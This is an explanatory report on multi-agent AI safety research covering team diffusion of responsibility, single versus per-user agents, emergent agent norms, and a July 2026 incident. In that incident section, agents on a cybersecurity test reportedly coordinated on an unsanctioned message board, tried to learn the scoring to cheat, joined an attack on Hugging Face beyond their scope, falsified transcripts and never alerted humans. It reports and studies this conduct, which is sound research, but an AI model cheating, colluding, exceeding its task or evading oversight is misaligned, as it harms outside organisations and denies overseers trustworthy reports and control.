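A second task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation but attracted many views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. In a third set of tests, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly worse on ethics than a single agent, but most other models showed smaller gaps. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or from tests of the same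 team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could also deal with it. They had a language model check the transcripts for whether any agent tested the whole sepsis program, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24.1 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs, but only 3.9 points more after adjusting for these three behaviours. This association doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. For the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

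The next table shows how much several changes improved the sepsis teams, in percentage points of cases caught.

| Change to the team | Improvement | Improvement after adjusting for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder that the manager made responsible for the whole program's safety and allowed to change any file. It seems to have helped by testing the program and fixing the problems it found. The safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. It did not lead to more testing, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious in their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable change in both programming tasks, although it only partly closed the gap for Opus 4.6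 on the recommender.

Group chat helped some models with the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety also did not reliably help. A likely reason is that none of these changes made one particular agent responsible for checking and fixing the finished program.

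A forum that asks all its members to report violations may have the same problem. It cannot let one owner's agent rewrite another's posts, but it can make a particular agent responsible for each check. Alechina and colleagues' token scheme does this by drawing one volunteer to check each post.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

Paliskara and colleagues, who ran the shared computing budget experiment described at the start, also tested three settings where agents served different users. In one, four users each wanted their code merged before a software release. With Claude Opus 5, a single agent serving all four achieved 92% of the value of the best possible plan, while separate agents achieved 81%. In another, patients needed urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the single agent succeeded in 84.6% of cases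 and separate agents in 70.2%.

In the third setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. A single agent met one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as a team did. The agent that placed the order was sent the request in 94% to 99% of the teams' completed runs, but had received it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs. In at least 65% of runs with each model, an agent also changed the order in a way that contradicted the request.

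The most effective remedy was a platform rule that blocked an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. With this rule, 73.1% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed met the request, compared with 45.5% when Paliskara and colleagues reran them without changes. When only a lead agent could place the order, 47.4% met the request, so appointing a lead does not help when the problem is unread messages.

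A single shared agent avoids many of these failures, but it has to see everyone's requests. Competing owners are unlikely to accept that, or to trust whoever runs the agent.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test in which each was supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they were trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the incident at OpenAI's offices.

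The agents soon developed norms for working together. They recognised "owners" of shared files and used the words "hold" and "veto" to stop one another from acting. These norms conflicted with the group's needs in one case, when a shared file disappeared and its owner, the only agent supposed to write to it, did not respond. Another agent looked at how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. Other agents followed the norms less carefully, and one gave the group only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal.

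These norms mainly served the group and did little to protect outsiders. In one exception, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea as manipulative. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined it. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

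METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human. None of them did. Some reasoned that it wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and others treated the message board as the authority to report to. Peer monitoring therefore failed almost completely, although the agents had seen plenty of evidence. A clear way to contact a person might have helped only the few agents that considered it, since hundreds never did.

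An outage on 4 July had already exposed an earlier round of this activity. The agents' heavy use of an internal system caused the outage, which led to a security investigation. OpenAI replaced the system on 6 July, which erased its messages, and restarted its experiments on 7 July. Agents were communicating again by 8 July.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits working out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so the cost was roughly $300 per transcript. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often accepted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR found no sign that it lied, but could not rule this out. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently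 as small tests. An operator monitoring this many agents would do better to use a different model and keep logs that the agents cannot alter.

### Norms that agents form themselves

*In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes three tests for whether a group of agents has formed a norm. The agents' behaviour must become more uniform, they must keep it uniform by rewarding or punishing one another, and similar groups must be able to settle on different behaviour. The race for faster trading fails the third test because competition pushes every market towards the highest possible speed.

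The paper applies these tests to an experiment by Ashery and colleagues, in which 24 language-model agents met in random pairs and each chose one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know it belonged to a larger group. The groups still settled on a shared name, and that name varied between runs, so it counts as a norm.

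In a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, also described in the paper, groups above a certain size always settled on the same word if they agreed at all. Small preferences the models had acquired in training grew stronger as the agents influenced one another. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. The large groups were simulated from the models' measured preferences, but the results suggest that a test with 20 agents may not predict how 10,000 will behave.

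Norms that agents form can also harm agents that follow the official rules. The paper cites pricing programs that learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to start a temporary price war to punish any program that undercut the others. Such programs would punish a seller that competed honestly, so a monitor cannot assume that an agent has done something wrong just because its peers sanction it.

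### Changing the rules or changing the agents

Researchers disagree about where to intervene. Abdullah X argues that safety in multi-agent systems is partly a problem of designing institutions, meaning the rules, the records of who may do what, and the enforcement around the agents. A platform can build these without controlling how other owners train their agents. The blocked orders in Paliskara and colleagues' experiment support this approach. Abdullah X's main experiment is weaker evidence about groups, because only one agent in each run made decisions.

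His smaller experiment had four active agents that shared 100 units of computing capacity, with each request limited to 30. When the agents could see the limit, some that needed less asked for exactly 30. This happened in 16 of 256 decisions by agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, compared with 2 when the limit was hidden. A short instruction to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero. The effect was small, but it shows that publishing a rule can encourage agents to use all that it allows.

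Another approach is to make each agent prosocial. Paliskara and colleagues suggest studying how to train agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users, because a shared workspace may have no lead or common instructions. Such training could work where no platform is in charge, but prosocial agents can still coordinate poorly. In an analysis that Abdullah X had not planned in advance, GPT-4.1 Mini agents used the shared capacity with 99.7% efficiency when each pursued its own payoff, and 82.5% when they pursued everyone's welfare. Some of the agents pursuing everyone's welfare had requested capacity for other agents' needs as well as their own.

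The Hugging Face incident raises a more serious objection, because the agents there were already prosocial towards one another. METR noticed no free riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Their cooperation made the group better at cheating and attacking. Prosocial training would therefore have to extend an agent's concern to people and organisations outside its group, and a platform would still need protection against agents without such training.

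*In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that researchers should first find out which norms models form on their own. Most experiments give agents points to maximise, so they cannot show what agents would treat as important without points. The paper proposes giving agents open-ended instructions instead, and comparing models before and after the later stages of training. Researchers should measure what agents do after a sanction, because an agent may apologise and carry on as before.

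This research could help a platform choose sanctions that work, but platforms that already host agents cannot wait for it. They can block clearly harmful actions and name an agent to check each result without a full theory of how models form norms. The paper also suggests replaying logs from real systems after removing some of the ways agents influence one another. The Hugging Face message board would be an obvious candidate for testing whether agents still respect file owners when nobody can issue a veto. However, about 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated.
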